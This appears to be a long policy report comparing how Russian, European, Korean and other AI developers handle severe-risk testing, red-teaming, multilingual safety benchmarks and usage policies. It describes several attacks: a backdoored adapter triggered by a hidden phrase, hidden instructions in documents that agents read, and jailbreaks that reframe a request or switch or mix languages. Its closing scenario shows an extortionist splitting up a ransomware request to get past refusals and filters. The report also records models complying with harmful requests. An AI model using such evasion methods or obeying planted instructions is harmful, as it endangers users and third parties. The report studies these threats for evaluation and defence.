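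An adapter is a small file of extra parameters that specialises a model for a task, such as assessing loan applications. It may also carry hidden behaviour. For example, an adapter that a bank downloads from the internet could make the model approve every application containing a certain phrase. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because testers wouldn't know the phrase.

Russia's regulators had already moved in the same direction. In December 2025 the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which regulates information security, added AI to its database of threats for the first time, as www1.ru (2025) reported. FSTEC listed models, training data, retrieval systems and adapters as possible targets, and tampering with an agent's settings as a method of attack. Organisations legally required to protect their information systems must take the database into account. In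 June 2026, Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026) set out the central bank's first recommendations on attacks against AI systems, with specific advice on payments. Sber published its update six weeks later. As a bank, it had commercial and regulatory reasons to start with security.

By publishing its threat model, Sber also helps smaller companies that couldn't write one themselves. A threat model is a general plan for defending systems, though. It could list AI models giving harmful advice as a threat, but someone would have to test GigaChat 4 to find out whether it gives such advice.

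### The defence that attacks

Sber built its latest security project, MARS, from teams of attacking AI agents, which look for vulnerabilities so that the system can protect against them. Stanislav Kuznetsov, deputy chairman of Sber's management board, presented MARS in November 2026 at AI Journey, a Moscow conference. Шафирко (2026), in *Сбер представил на AI Journey 2026 систему противодействия атакам ИИ*, quotes him as arguing that the only answer to attackers who use AI is a defence that also uses it.

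Kuznetsov is probably right that human defenders alone will be too slow. But a system that finds flaws in Sber's software could also find them in other organizations' software, much like the offensive model LG is training in Korea. The danger from MARS depends on how capable it is and who is allowed to use it.

At the same conference, experts discussed whether Russian organisations could repel attacks by models of the Mythos class, according to Lenta.ru's *На AI Journey рассказали о защите от киберугроз нового класса* (2026). Mythos is a line of Anthropic models with strong hacking skills. The concern was sensible, because the day before that report appeared, Sber had released a powerful agent model of its own at the conference, which attackers anywhere can also download.

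### What Sber published with GigaChat 4

GigaChat 4 has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for each token. Sber released the weights on 26 November 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, even commercially. Antipov reports that Sber also published intermediate versions from training and a base version, which is the model before it is trained to be an assistant. Developers normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests during that training, so a person who wants a version without refusals may not need to remove them.

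The cost of running the model limits this danger somewhat. Sber's example set-up uses two servers with eight Nvidia H100 processors each. That is far more computing power than a home computer has, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could afford it. A smaller version with 37 billion parameters runs on a single H100. The smaller version has the more restrictive licence, which suggests that Sber based the terms on commercial reasons rather than on how much harm each model could do.

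Sber promoted GigaChat 4 mainly for its ability to work independently. The model can plan a task, act, check the result and correct its mistakes for several hours in the background without user input, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026). To do this, it needs access to code, files, search, outside services and other models. A hidden instruction like the one in the invoice does the most damage under these conditions, because the agent reads many documents written by strangers, has the tools to act on them, and works unsupervised for hours. Sber's own threat model is therefore directly relevant to its flagship. Sber could test the model's resistance by planting hidden instructions in a few hundred documents and publishing how often GigaChat 4 follows them.

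GigaChat 4's skills also give Sber a reason to test for severe risk. Sber measured GigaChat 4 at 71% and Mistral's Large 4 at 78% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well a model works through a computer's command line. Hackers need command-line skill, though hacking takes other skills too. Mistral had outsiders red-team Large 4 before publishing the weights.

There is no known published test of whether GigaChat 4 would help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. Sber's launch statement and Antipov focus on what the model can do, as launch coverage usually does. If Sber ran such tests, the results would more likely be in the technical report or the model card that it published alongside the weights, so their absence from the press is only weak evidence that Sber didn't run them.

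The model card for the previous flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, is a poor precedent. It has 35 rows of benchmark results on knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, but none on safety. It mentions no red-teaming and sets no limits on use. Its "Alignment" section describes the sequence of training stages that produced the assistant, whereas AI safety researchers use the word for making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Sber credits the last stage with making the model better at following instructions. The stages may also have included training the model to refuse some requests, but the card doesn't show whether they did.

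Sber does measure some milder harms. The GigaChat team submitted a model to MERA, a Russian set of benchmarks, where it scored 0.87 on choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers and 0.88 on recognising hate speech. These tests are relevant to content moderation, but a model that can tell a bad answer from a good one may still give the bad one when a user asks for it.

A useful test of a base model, such as Yandex's experimental one from September, would measure what it could help someone do after a little further training. A test of how often it refuses would mean little.

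### Who signed the Russian codes

Sberbank, Yandex, VK, Rostelecom, MTS and other Russian companies also adopted an industry-wide AI ethics code in October 2021, according to RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021). The code had 1,294 signatories by spring 2026, according to a copy of the website for AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code* from that time. About a third of them joined on one day in September 2024, when 423 organisations signed at a technology congress, according to AI Alliance Russia's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024). Few of those 423 can be developers of large models, and they probably did not have to change much to sign.

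The Code is voluntary and applies only to civil uses of AI. Signatories agree to follow its recommendations, which range from avoiding discrimination to giving AI systems "the maximum possible protection from unauthorized interference". They are to appoint an ethics officer, preferably when they join and otherwise within two months. The Code sets no penalty for failing to do any of this, but the authorities and other partners may take membership into account when they hand out support.

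Two clauses come close to addressing severe risk. In one, signatories accept a ban on developing AI systems "capable of purposefully causing harm" to life, health, property or the environment. The ban applies to hardly any existing system if the purpose has to be the system's own. If a user's purpose is enough, it applies to every large model that can write malware, including GigaChat 4, but nobody seems to read it that way.

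The other clause is headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems", which means AI that builds better AI. Including this in 2021 was far-sighted, and neither Cohere's framework nor Naver's current one covers it. But in the clause, AI Alliance Russia asks signatories to cooperate in identifying how people might design "general" AI and in preventing the threats it carries, and says the state should control the use of such systems. The clause doesn't define "general", so a developer cannot tell when its model qualifies.

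The Code's vague wording needs strict interpretation, but people from the companies it covers help interpret it. Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, chairs the commission that implements the Code and sits on the working group that assesses whether signatories comply. Yandex's Alexander Krainov is also on the commission and leads its group on best practices. Their expertise is valuable, but such a commission would find it hard to rule against Sber or Yandex. In TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*, an outside specialist, Ludmila Bogatyreva of the agency Polylog, criticized the wording, noting that signatories must provide human supervision only where it is "reasonably applicable".

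According to ITMO News, a smaller group adopted a declaration on generative AI in March 2024, following presidential orders. The document, AI Alliance Russia's *Declaration on responsible use of generative AI*, lists only ten signatories. MTS AI, one of the ten, describes the others as leaders in Russian AI, so Sber and Yandex are probably among them.

The declaration is more practical than the Code. Under its Russian text, developers should test services thoroughly before launch, monitor them afterwards, study reports of incorrect or illegal output, and give users an address for complaints. They should also have experts from different fields check whether the content meets moral norms and whether the service resists hacking. A model willing to give advice on spreading a disease could pass both checks. Most moral reviewers would object to such advice if they saw it, but a panel looking for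 indecent or offensive answers may not include anyone who would think to ask for it, or who could tell whether it would work.

All of this is separate from binding law, including Russia's AI law of 2026, which belongs with the discussion of state ties.

### Tests, thresholds and the power to stop a release

A developer that takes severe risk seriously should be able to explain how it tests for that risk, which results would trigger action and who can stop a release. The table compares four of the Russian documents on these points.

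| Document | Test for severe risk | Threshold | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex's bug bounty | None | None | Not covered |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra model card | No results | None | Not covered |
| AI Ethics Code | General risk assessment, with outside assessors in special cases | None | No one named |
| Generative AI declaration | General testing before launch | None | No one named |

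Not every gap is a failure, since a bug bounty doesn't have to explain who approves releases. The gaps matter because Yandex and Sber don't cover them in a safety framework. Neither company is on METR's list of developers with published frameworks. But neither signed the Seoul commitments, so unlike Mistral, they have not broken a promise to publish one.

As with Mistral, the gaps don't prove that the companies do no testing, but someone who downloads GigaChat 4 can't benefit from tests that Sber keeps private.

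A threshold would also need a fixed test method, as Sber's own figures show. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 2 in its model card. In the November comparison that Antipov reports, the same model, by then the previous generation, scored 30%. Sber most likely changed the test conditions, for example by letting the model reason for longer or giving it a better agent program. If Sber had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 25%, the old flagship would have needed them under one test but not the other.

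The Code encourages developers to let people cancel an AI system's decisions, and it gives each company an ethics officer. That officer handles correspondence about ethics, which is different from having the authority to tell the management board to postpone its launch at the country's main AI conference. Sber can still remove GigaChat 4 from its own assistant, but it can no longer withdraw the weights. Only someone with the power to stop the release before 26 November could have kept the weights from a dangerous user, and Sber has not named that person in its ethics code, its previous model card or its launch statement.

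## Red-teaming and evaluation, and who checks the results

Anyone with the power to stop a release needs test results to decide whether to do so. The main kinds of test are red-teaming, refusal benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### What each kind of test can prove

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave in any way they can. A tester might ask for a phishing email, get a refusal, and then ask for the same email as "training material for our staff". If the model complies, the tester has found a weakness the developer can work on. If the tester finds nothing, someone with more time or imagination may still succeed. The result also depends on the tester's expertise, because it takes a linguist to catch some slurs and a chemist to notice that a recipe would work.

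A refusal benchmark is a fixed list of requests, and another AI model usually grades the answers. Every model gets the same list, so benchmarks are good for comparing models. But developers can tune their models to public lists, and a model that refuses too much can still score well on a list that contains only harmful requests.

Suppose two models each get 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

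| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98 | 90 |
| Harmless requests refused | 40 | 3 |
| Score on harmful requests only | 98% | 90% |
| Right decisions out of 200 | 158 (79%) | 187 (93.5%) |

Model A looks safer on the harmful requests alone, but a program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would score better than both models. The combined score corrects for this but weights all mistakes equally. If the harmful requests are about nerve gas, model B's eight extra answers could matter far more than model A's 37 extra refusals. Developers should therefore publish both refusal rates.

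Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do when it isn't refusing. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 what had gone wrong in 52 laboratory protocols and compared its answers with those of 12 scientists with doctorates. The most convincing tests use volunteers. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial to test whether language models helped novices with physical laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. The control group had only the internet.

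A high score in such an evaluation is good evidence of ability, although making a weapon takes much more than correcting a protocol. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to elicit the model's full abilities.

### Mistral's benchmark results

The appendix to the Future of Life Institute's index contains detailed benchmark scores for Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4. Higher scores are better in every row except the last.

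| Benchmark | Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Z.ai GLM 5.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, average of the next five | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (plainly harmful requests) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| HarmBench (resistance to jailbreaks) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| AnthropicRedTeam (hostile conversations) | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| XSTest (balance of caution and helpfulness) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
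| BBQ (social bias) | 0.14 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| AIR-Bench (refusal of forbidden requests) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| TrustLLM (general trustworthiness) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Center for AI Safety average (lower is better) | 69 | 60 | 55 | 35 |

Large 3 usually refused harmful requests made in plain words. It did much worse on HarmBench, which tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), so its safeguards were easy to defeat.

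The HELM average probably makes Mistral Large 3 look worse than it was. Each BBQ question has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.33, but Large 3 scored 0.14. BBQ's graders accept only an exact match, so the model may have lost points for writing a sentence instead of a letter. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, and its HELM average comes to the reported 0.87 only if that zero is excluded. Without BBQ, Large 3's average would be about 0.8, slightly above GLM 5.1's.

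Large 3's AIR-Bench result is harder to excuse. The benchmark has 5,694 requests that break government rules or company policies, and Large 3 properly refused 40% of them. The next-worst model refused 77%. In the category that includes cybersecurity, Large 3 refused only 21%. AIR-Bench rewards excessive caution, which probably helped the top scorer, GLM 5.1, since its low XSTest score suggests that it also refuses many harmless questions. But Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many forbidden requests as Large 3 and had the same XSTest score, so Mistral could have made its model much stricter without making it less helpful.

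Large 3 also refused none of the hazardous, expert-level virology questions in a test from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. DeepSeek's model refused none either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost none, so the problem is not limited to Mistral. A model that doesn't refuse may still give wrong answers, and Mistral would have needed a dangerous-capability evaluation to find out how useful Large 3's answers were. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of one for Large 3 in biology, cybersecurity or any other area it checked, and no public mention of outside testing before release.

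Mistral did better with Large 4, which outsiders red-teamed, but its published refusal rate for the model covers only cyber requests. Anyone with enough computing power can now run AIR-Bench on Large 4 to see how much has changed.

### What Korean developers test

Naver has had a red team since 2021. NAVER (2024) wrote that the team regularly tests HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas, and named five of them: hate speech, violence, biased information, factual errors and copyright infringement. Testers pick a topic and a strategy, such as role-play or a false premise, and Naver uses the results to train the model further. Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* reported in April 2024 that the model had scored 67.32 for "harmlessness", six or seven points above Meta's Llama 2. That score averaged truthfulness and bias, so it did not measure whether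 the model would refuse dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb.

LG AI Research gives safety more prominence than most developers. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) includes a safety benchmark, KGC-Safety, among its eight main results, alongside mathematics and coding. LG AI Research announced that the next version, K-EXAONE 2.0, averaged 94.6 on KGC-Safety, which covers Korean and global safety standards, and ROK-Fortress, which covers geopolitically sensitive subjects. An average of two such different tests could hide a weak result on one of them.

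LG's scores have also risen quickly. *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)*, Wizwand's third-party copy of the results, lists a score of 96.1 for the first K-EXAONE, up from 58.0 for LG's previous model, EXAONE 4.0. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 73.0. Some of LG's 38-point gain is surely real, but LG developed KGC-Safety itself and would have known what to train for, so a high score from LG is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from OpenAI.

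A rival's tests are a useful check on a developer's own results. In *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), the telecommunications company KT compared its models with LG's older EXAONE 3.5. The smallest EXAONE avoided unsafe answers 66% of the time, and a larger version did better in all three risk areas. Both companies have a reason to skew safety results in their own favor. KT also adapted XSTest into Korean to test whether models refuse too much, and more developers should test for this.

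Kim (2026) reports in *Kakao's Lightweight Language Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* that Kakao's small Kanana-2 models outscored similar-sized models from Google and Alibaba on AssurAI, a test that Kakao helped develop, with a composite score of 0.70.

### YandexGPT, Falcon and Aya in three languages

One outside study covers models from Yandex, TII and Cohere. *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 8,169 questions in Kazakh and Russian. About a third of the questions were openly harmful, a third disguised a harmful purpose, and a third sounded harmful but were not. GPT-4o graded the answers. In a sample of 1,000 answers per language, it agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on whether an answer was safe.

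The table gives the percentage of safe answers for five of the models. Aya101 comes from Cohere's research arm.

| Model | Developer | Russian | Kazakh | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT | Yandex | 93.6 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| Claude | Anthropic | 93.5 | 96.5 | 98.6 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 87.6 | 95.8 | 95.7 |
| Falcon3-10B | TII | 84.7 | 87.1 | 96.8 |
| Aya101 | Cohere | 84.5 | 72.4 | 96.6 |

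YandexGPT ranked safest in Russian, with 282 unsafe answers to Claude's 283, and Claude ranked safest in Kazakh. The grader disagrees with humans about one time in eleven, so the two models are effectively tied in Russian.

The totals also hide a large difference in which questions the two models got wrong.

| Russian questions | Number asked | Unsafe answers, YandexGPT | Unsafe answers, Claude |
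|---|---|---|---|
| General harms | 2,724 | 200 | 18 |
| Of these, malicious uses | not separated here | 125 | 10 |
| Sensitive local topics | 1,659 | 82 | 265 |

YandexGPT did well because of its answers on local topics, such as politics, disputed history and ethnic relations in Kazakhstan and Russia. On malicious uses, which include help with illegal activities, it gave more than twelve times as many unsafe answers as Claude. That category matters most for severe risk, so it would be misleading to cite this study as evidence that YandexGPT was the safest model in Russian without specifying the topics on which it was safe.

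Some of YandexGPT's success on local topics also came from not answering. Goloburda and colleagues found that it often replied "I don't know" or told the user to look on the internet, sometimes in Russian when the question was in Kazakh. They suspect that a filter outside the model wrote these replies. They count every refusal as safe, even when the question is harmless, so such a filter would raise the score in the same way as model A's caution. The score would be the same whether Yandex had built the filter to protect users or to avoid trouble with the authorities.

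Most of the researchers work at MBZUAI, which helped to build one of the twelve models, Sherkala-Chat. It ranked in the middle, so there is no sign that they favoured it. The bigger limitation is that the study, published in July 2025, tested older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so its results are a poor guide to what Yandex, TII or Cohere offers today. Some of the same researchers also published an Arabic safety test in 2025, which would suit TII's newer Arabic models.

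### Why safety in English may not carry over

A model that learned chemistry mainly from English textbooks can usually explain it in Korean, but it may not refuse harmful requests as reliably in Korean, because it learned to refuse from far fewer examples, most of them in English. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that safety training can be less effective in other languages, especially those with little training text. Attackers can exploit this by translating a request, mixing languages or writing in a different script.

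Aya101, for example, gave safe answers to 97% of the questions in English but only 72% in Kazakh. The local topics in the Kazakh questions, which the English ones may have lacked, don't explain the gap, because Aya101 did just as badly on the general questions alone. YandexGPT, by contrast, gave safe answers to about 93% of the general questions in Russian but only 80% of the questions in English, so a Russian speaker could have got round some of its safeguards by switching to English.

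A model may give more unsafe answers when a question mixes languages. Goloburda and colleagues put 500 openly harmful questions to Llama 3.1 70B, and it gave 34 unsafe answers in Russian, 50 in Kazakh and 86 when the questions mixed the two. Many people in Kazakhstan mix them in everyday speech.

Local developers can hire native speakers who know the slang, the laws and the old quarrels to write and grade training examples. A filter trained on English, for example, might mistake a Korean insult about someone's home region for a remark about geography. This local knowledge helps most with offensive or sensitive content. It isn't needed to identify dangerous pathogens, so a local developer that is good at catching insults may still be far behind Anthropic on biology.

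A model can also seem safe in a language because it barely understands the language, and that kind of safety disappears as its understanding improves. Most of the twelve models scored higher on safety in Kazakh than in Russian, and Goloburda and colleagues suggest that some of them misunderstood the Kazakh questions and replied with harmless generalities.

### What governments found in ten languages

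*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison, in which government institutes from eight countries and the EU tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. They used up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Native speakers checked the translations, and both people and an AI model graded the answers.

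One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Both usually did slightly worse outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Both models, however, protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

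The institutes did not reveal which score belonged to which model, so nobody can use the results to judge Mistral. It is also uncertain which Mistral model they used. Vij and colleagues put both models at 20 to 30 billion parameters, which fits Gemma 2 but not the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2. They also ran most of the tests only once.

The most useful finding is that the AI grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 6.7% of the Korean ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the AI grader accepted an answer that the human grader rejected. For example, one prompt gave a man's name and address and asked whether a lock of his hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in, then recommended talking to a lawyer.

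This matters for developers' own scores because AI graders produce many of them. If a company's grader accepts any answer that opens with a warning, the company can raise its score by training the model to add warnings. Some newer tests prevent this. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean test that uses images as well as text, counts an answer as unsafe if it contains a single highly harmful sentence, even if the answer also includes warnings.

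### Does anyone publish a dangerous-capability result?

Safety results have been published for models from all the main developers, but they mostly measure ordinary harms, and the results for Yandex, TII and Cohere are for older models.

| Developer | Model or service | What the test measured | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Large 4 | Refusal of malicious cyber requests | Mistral |
| Naver | Its AI services in 2026 | 110 kinds of service risk | Naver |
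| LG | K-EXAONE 2.0 | Korean and global safety standards, geopolitical topics | LG |
| Sber | A GigaChat model | Recognising hate speech and choosing better answers, in Russian | GigaChat team |
| Yandex | YandexGPT | Harmful answers in three languages | Goloburda and colleagues |
| TII | Falcon3-10B | Harmful answers in three languages | Goloburda and colleagues |
| Cohere | Aya101 | Harmful answers in three languages | Goloburda and colleagues |

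None of these tests measures whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. G42's X-Risks Leaderboard comes closer because it covers both risks.

Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because developers like to advertise their models' skill at it. Anthropic used CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, to assess the risks of Claude Opus 4.7. Z.ai also published a CyberGym score, 43.2% for GLM-5, but the Future of Life Institute did not count it as risk assessment. That seems right, because a high score is a selling point unless the developer has decided what score would be too high. The cybersecurity ranking that Mistral advertises for Large 4 has the same problem.

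### Who checks from outside

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test AI models and develop better ways to test them. About ten work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). No institute from Russia or the United Arab Emirates took part in the ten-language test, so Yandex, Sber, G42 and TII have no obvious domestic institute to bring them into this work.

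The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has spent much of its time learning how to test. Its first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1, found that small differences in method could have a large effect on the results, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons between different companies' scores. Alongside the ten-language test, the institutes examined Mistral Large's cyber abilities with over 130,000 prompts and 40 tasks for agents (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*). A third exercise, in 2025, covered agents, and the EU's AI Office helped run the cyber part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

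Singapore has gone furthest in testing across cultures. It led the ten-language exercise, and in late 2024 it recruited more than 350 people from nine countries to look for stereotypes in four models, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

Japan mostly helps companies evaluate their own systems. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) assigns evaluation mainly to the managers who develop or provide the AI system. They know the system best but also have the most to lose from a delay. In May 2026 the institute's director presented a project to build a Japanese benchmark for safety and security (Murakami (2026), in *JAI-Trust*). The benchmark would at least let outsiders compare the results.

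South Korea's institute tests models only after their release. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42, and the country had no procedure for testing a model beforehand, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026).

The South Korean government published its first safety evaluation of a Korean model in December 2025. Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 scored higher than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), but both of those models dated from 2024, which made the comparison easy to win. In August 2026, the government chose which teams would stay in its sovereign AI programme by giving 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions, according to 안's *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지* (2026). Safety had no separate score, though the experts or the benchmarks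 may have covered it.

### Access before release

Institutes depend on the developer for access to a closed model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside evaluators more than two weeks of pre-release access to its models, including versions that don't refuse requests. Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute an early version of Claude Opus 4.7 with its full reasoning visible.

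Mistral Large has open weights, so the institutes could test it without Mistral's help, and their test does not show that the company cooperated. They could test GigaChat 4 the same way, even though Sber has no ties to the network.

Among developers outside the United States and China, Mistral has reported the most meaningful access for outside testers, during the preview of Large 4. It hasn't named the state authorities that took part, and they haven't published their findings. In April 2024, Korea's science ministry hosted an event where about 700 members of the public looked for weaknesses in models from the Korean companies Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and FortyTwoMaru.

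The Code of Practice that Mistral signed should make outside testing routine for its most capable models. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess any model that poses systemic risk, and must give them a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. A company is exempt if it can't find suitable evaluators or if the model is as safe as one that has already passed.

The testing of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shows how governments could publicly assess a model before its developer releases the weights. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of the British and American institutes' tests of the model's hacking skills. Mistral also left a gap, of about three weeks, between the preview of Large 4 and the release of its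 weights. That would have been long enough for a European institute to publish a preliminary assessment while Mistral could still decide not to release them.

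## Usage policies and what open weights do to them

A developer's usage policy lists what customers and users may not do with its models. Customers accept the policy as part of their contract when a model runs on the developer's servers. If the weights are open, the developer has to put any rules into the licence, the legal terms on which people may copy and use the model.

### Rules for models on the developer's servers

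Mistral, Cohere and Yandex publish rules for customers of their online services. The table compares Mistral's *Usage Policy* (version of 28 November 2025), Cohere's *Usage Policy* (last updated on 21 November 2024) and Yandex's rules for its cloud platform (in force from 7 September 2026).

| Subject | Mistral | Cohere | Yandex Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No content on weapons development | No production, sale, trafficking or marketing | No explanations of how to use explosives and other weapons |
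| Cyberattacks | No malware or exploiting of vulnerabilities (newer rule) | No malware, phishing or unauthorised access | No malware or network attacks |
| Sexual content involving minors | Banned; Mistral reports it to the police and closes the account | Banned; Cohere reports it to the authorities | Banned |
| Elections | No false information that undermines a political process | No propaganda, and no discouraging people from voting | Not named |
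| Surveillance | General ban on invading privacy | No illegal surveillance or predictive policing | Not named |
| Military use | No content on "military and warfare" | Not named | Not named |
| Duties of business customers | Report violations they find | Bind their own users to similar rules | Take full responsibility for their content |

The November 2025 text of Mistral's usage policy does not include its rule on cyberattacks. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the rule in *Mistral AI Usage Policy* from the current version, dated 11 June 2026. The June revision was minor. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Mistral updated a product name, moved reports of violations to a web form, and replaced a promise to investigate them "promptly" with one to act "as soon as possible".

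Yandex's rules cover everything customers put on its cloud, including ordinary websites. Its *Terms of Use of Specific Services* shows that AI Studio, its model service, has separate terms, which may fill some of the gaps in the table.

Cohere's rules are the most precise of the three, and they exempt security and safety research that Cohere has authorised. Mistral's ban on "exploiting vulnerabilities" could prohibit the normal work of security testers, who attack clients' networks with the clients' permission.

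Cohere also places the most demands on business customers. A company that builds a public homework chatbot on Cohere's model has to hold its users to much the same rules as Cohere's own, tell them that they are talking to an AI, and add controls for children. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* require business customers to promptly report any content they identify as breaking the company's usage policy.

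### Rules for models that people download

Mistral's usage policy does not apply to its open models or products that run on a customer's or partner's machines. Mistral may set some rules for open models elsewhere, since ConductAtlas's computer-generated analysis of the Mistral Medium 3.5 model card refers to bans on weapons development and malicious code.

The other five developers publish weights under very different terms. The table covers Cohere Labs' undated policy for downloadable models, NAVER's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Model License Agreement* (April 2025), Yandex's licence for YandexGPT 5 Lite (2025), TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Falcon 3 (December 2024), and the MIT licence under which Sber released GigaChat 4 in November 2026.

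| Subject | Cohere Labs | Naver | Yandex | TII | Sber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and military use | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | No rule |
| Cyberattacks | Phishing only | Not named | Not named | Not named | No rule |
| Sexual content involving minors | Banned | Banned where illegal | Banned | No exploiting or harming minors | No rule |
| Elections | General ban on deliberate misinformation | Not named | Not named | General ban on harmful falsehoods | No rule |
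| Surveillance | No collecting private data unlawfully | No illegal surveillance | No output that violates privacy | Not named | No rule |
| Duties when passing the model on | Don't allow others to break the rules | Bind later users | Include the licence | Bind later users, under the Falcon 2 licence | Include the licence |

All of these developers except Sber also have a general rule against illegal use, so using Falcon 3 to make nerve gas would break TII's terms in almost any country. But TII's four short rules give an honest user little guidance. Read literally, its ban on harming "living beings in any way" would stop a farmer from asking about rat poison.

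Cohere's usage policy for downloadable models should be more detailed than the one for its own servers, because downloads are where Cohere has the least control. Instead, the server policy names weapons, hacking and predictive policing, while the shorter policy for downloadable models names none of them. Difficulty of enforcement doesn't seem to explain the omission, because the shorter policy still forbids generating synthetic data for commercial purposes, which must be just as hard to detect on somebody else's computer.

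Naver's and Yandex's licences also set clearer limits on commercial use than on dangerous uses. Naver requires companies to request a separate licence if they have more than 10 million monthly users or compete with Naver. Yandex requires commercial users to negotiate new terms once they generate 10 million tokens in a month.

### How a developer enforces its rules

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can enforce its usage policy at several points. It can train the model to refuse forbidden requests and use filters to check both users' messages and the model's answers. It can also keep records of conversations and look for patterns, such as one customer trying forty versions of the same forbidden request. Then it can suspend the account or call the police. Yandex reserves the right to suspend customers without notice and to copy the memory of their virtual machines when it investigates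 abuse.

Privacy protections limit this monitoring. Customers of Yandex's model service can switch off the logging of their requests, and Yandex's *Common instance models* recommends doing so for sensitive information. Clinics have good reason to switch logging off, but fraudsters can do so too.

A strict rule may also fail because the model doesn't follow it. Euronews (2025) reported in May that Mistral's Pixtral-Large model had complied with a request for help persuading a minor to meet for sex, with a note that the answer was only for awareness and prevention. Mistral said it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the findings. It was already working on the problem with Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children.

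When someone downloads the weights, the filters, records and accounts stay on the developer's servers. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but the user can weaken it with further training. The licence still applies, and it can influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect. Naver can end the licence of anyone who breaks it and require them to delete the model. Yandex's licence ends automatically on any violation. But the developer can only enforce these terms if it finds out about the violation, which it can't do when a criminal keeps a copy offline.

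The rules on removing safeguards can also be unclear. Yandex's licence forbids users to bypass the model's protections, while www1.ru's *Yandex Unveils New AI Model* (2025) describes YandexGPT 5 Lite as having basic ethical settings that users can adapt. A bank that trains the model to discuss fraud more frankly could be adapting those settings or breaking the licence.

### The same request to two copies of a model

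Suppose an extortionist wants ransomware that will spread through a hospital's network and encrypt the patient records. He first tries a model hosted on the developer's servers.

He types the request plainly, and the model refuses. He then calls the program a "backup tool" and asks for it in pieces. The model writes the encryption code, which is harmless by itself. When he asks how to stop the hospital from restoring its backups, the output filter blocks the answer. After a dozen more attempts, the monitoring system flags his account. An employee reads the conversation, closes the account and reports him.

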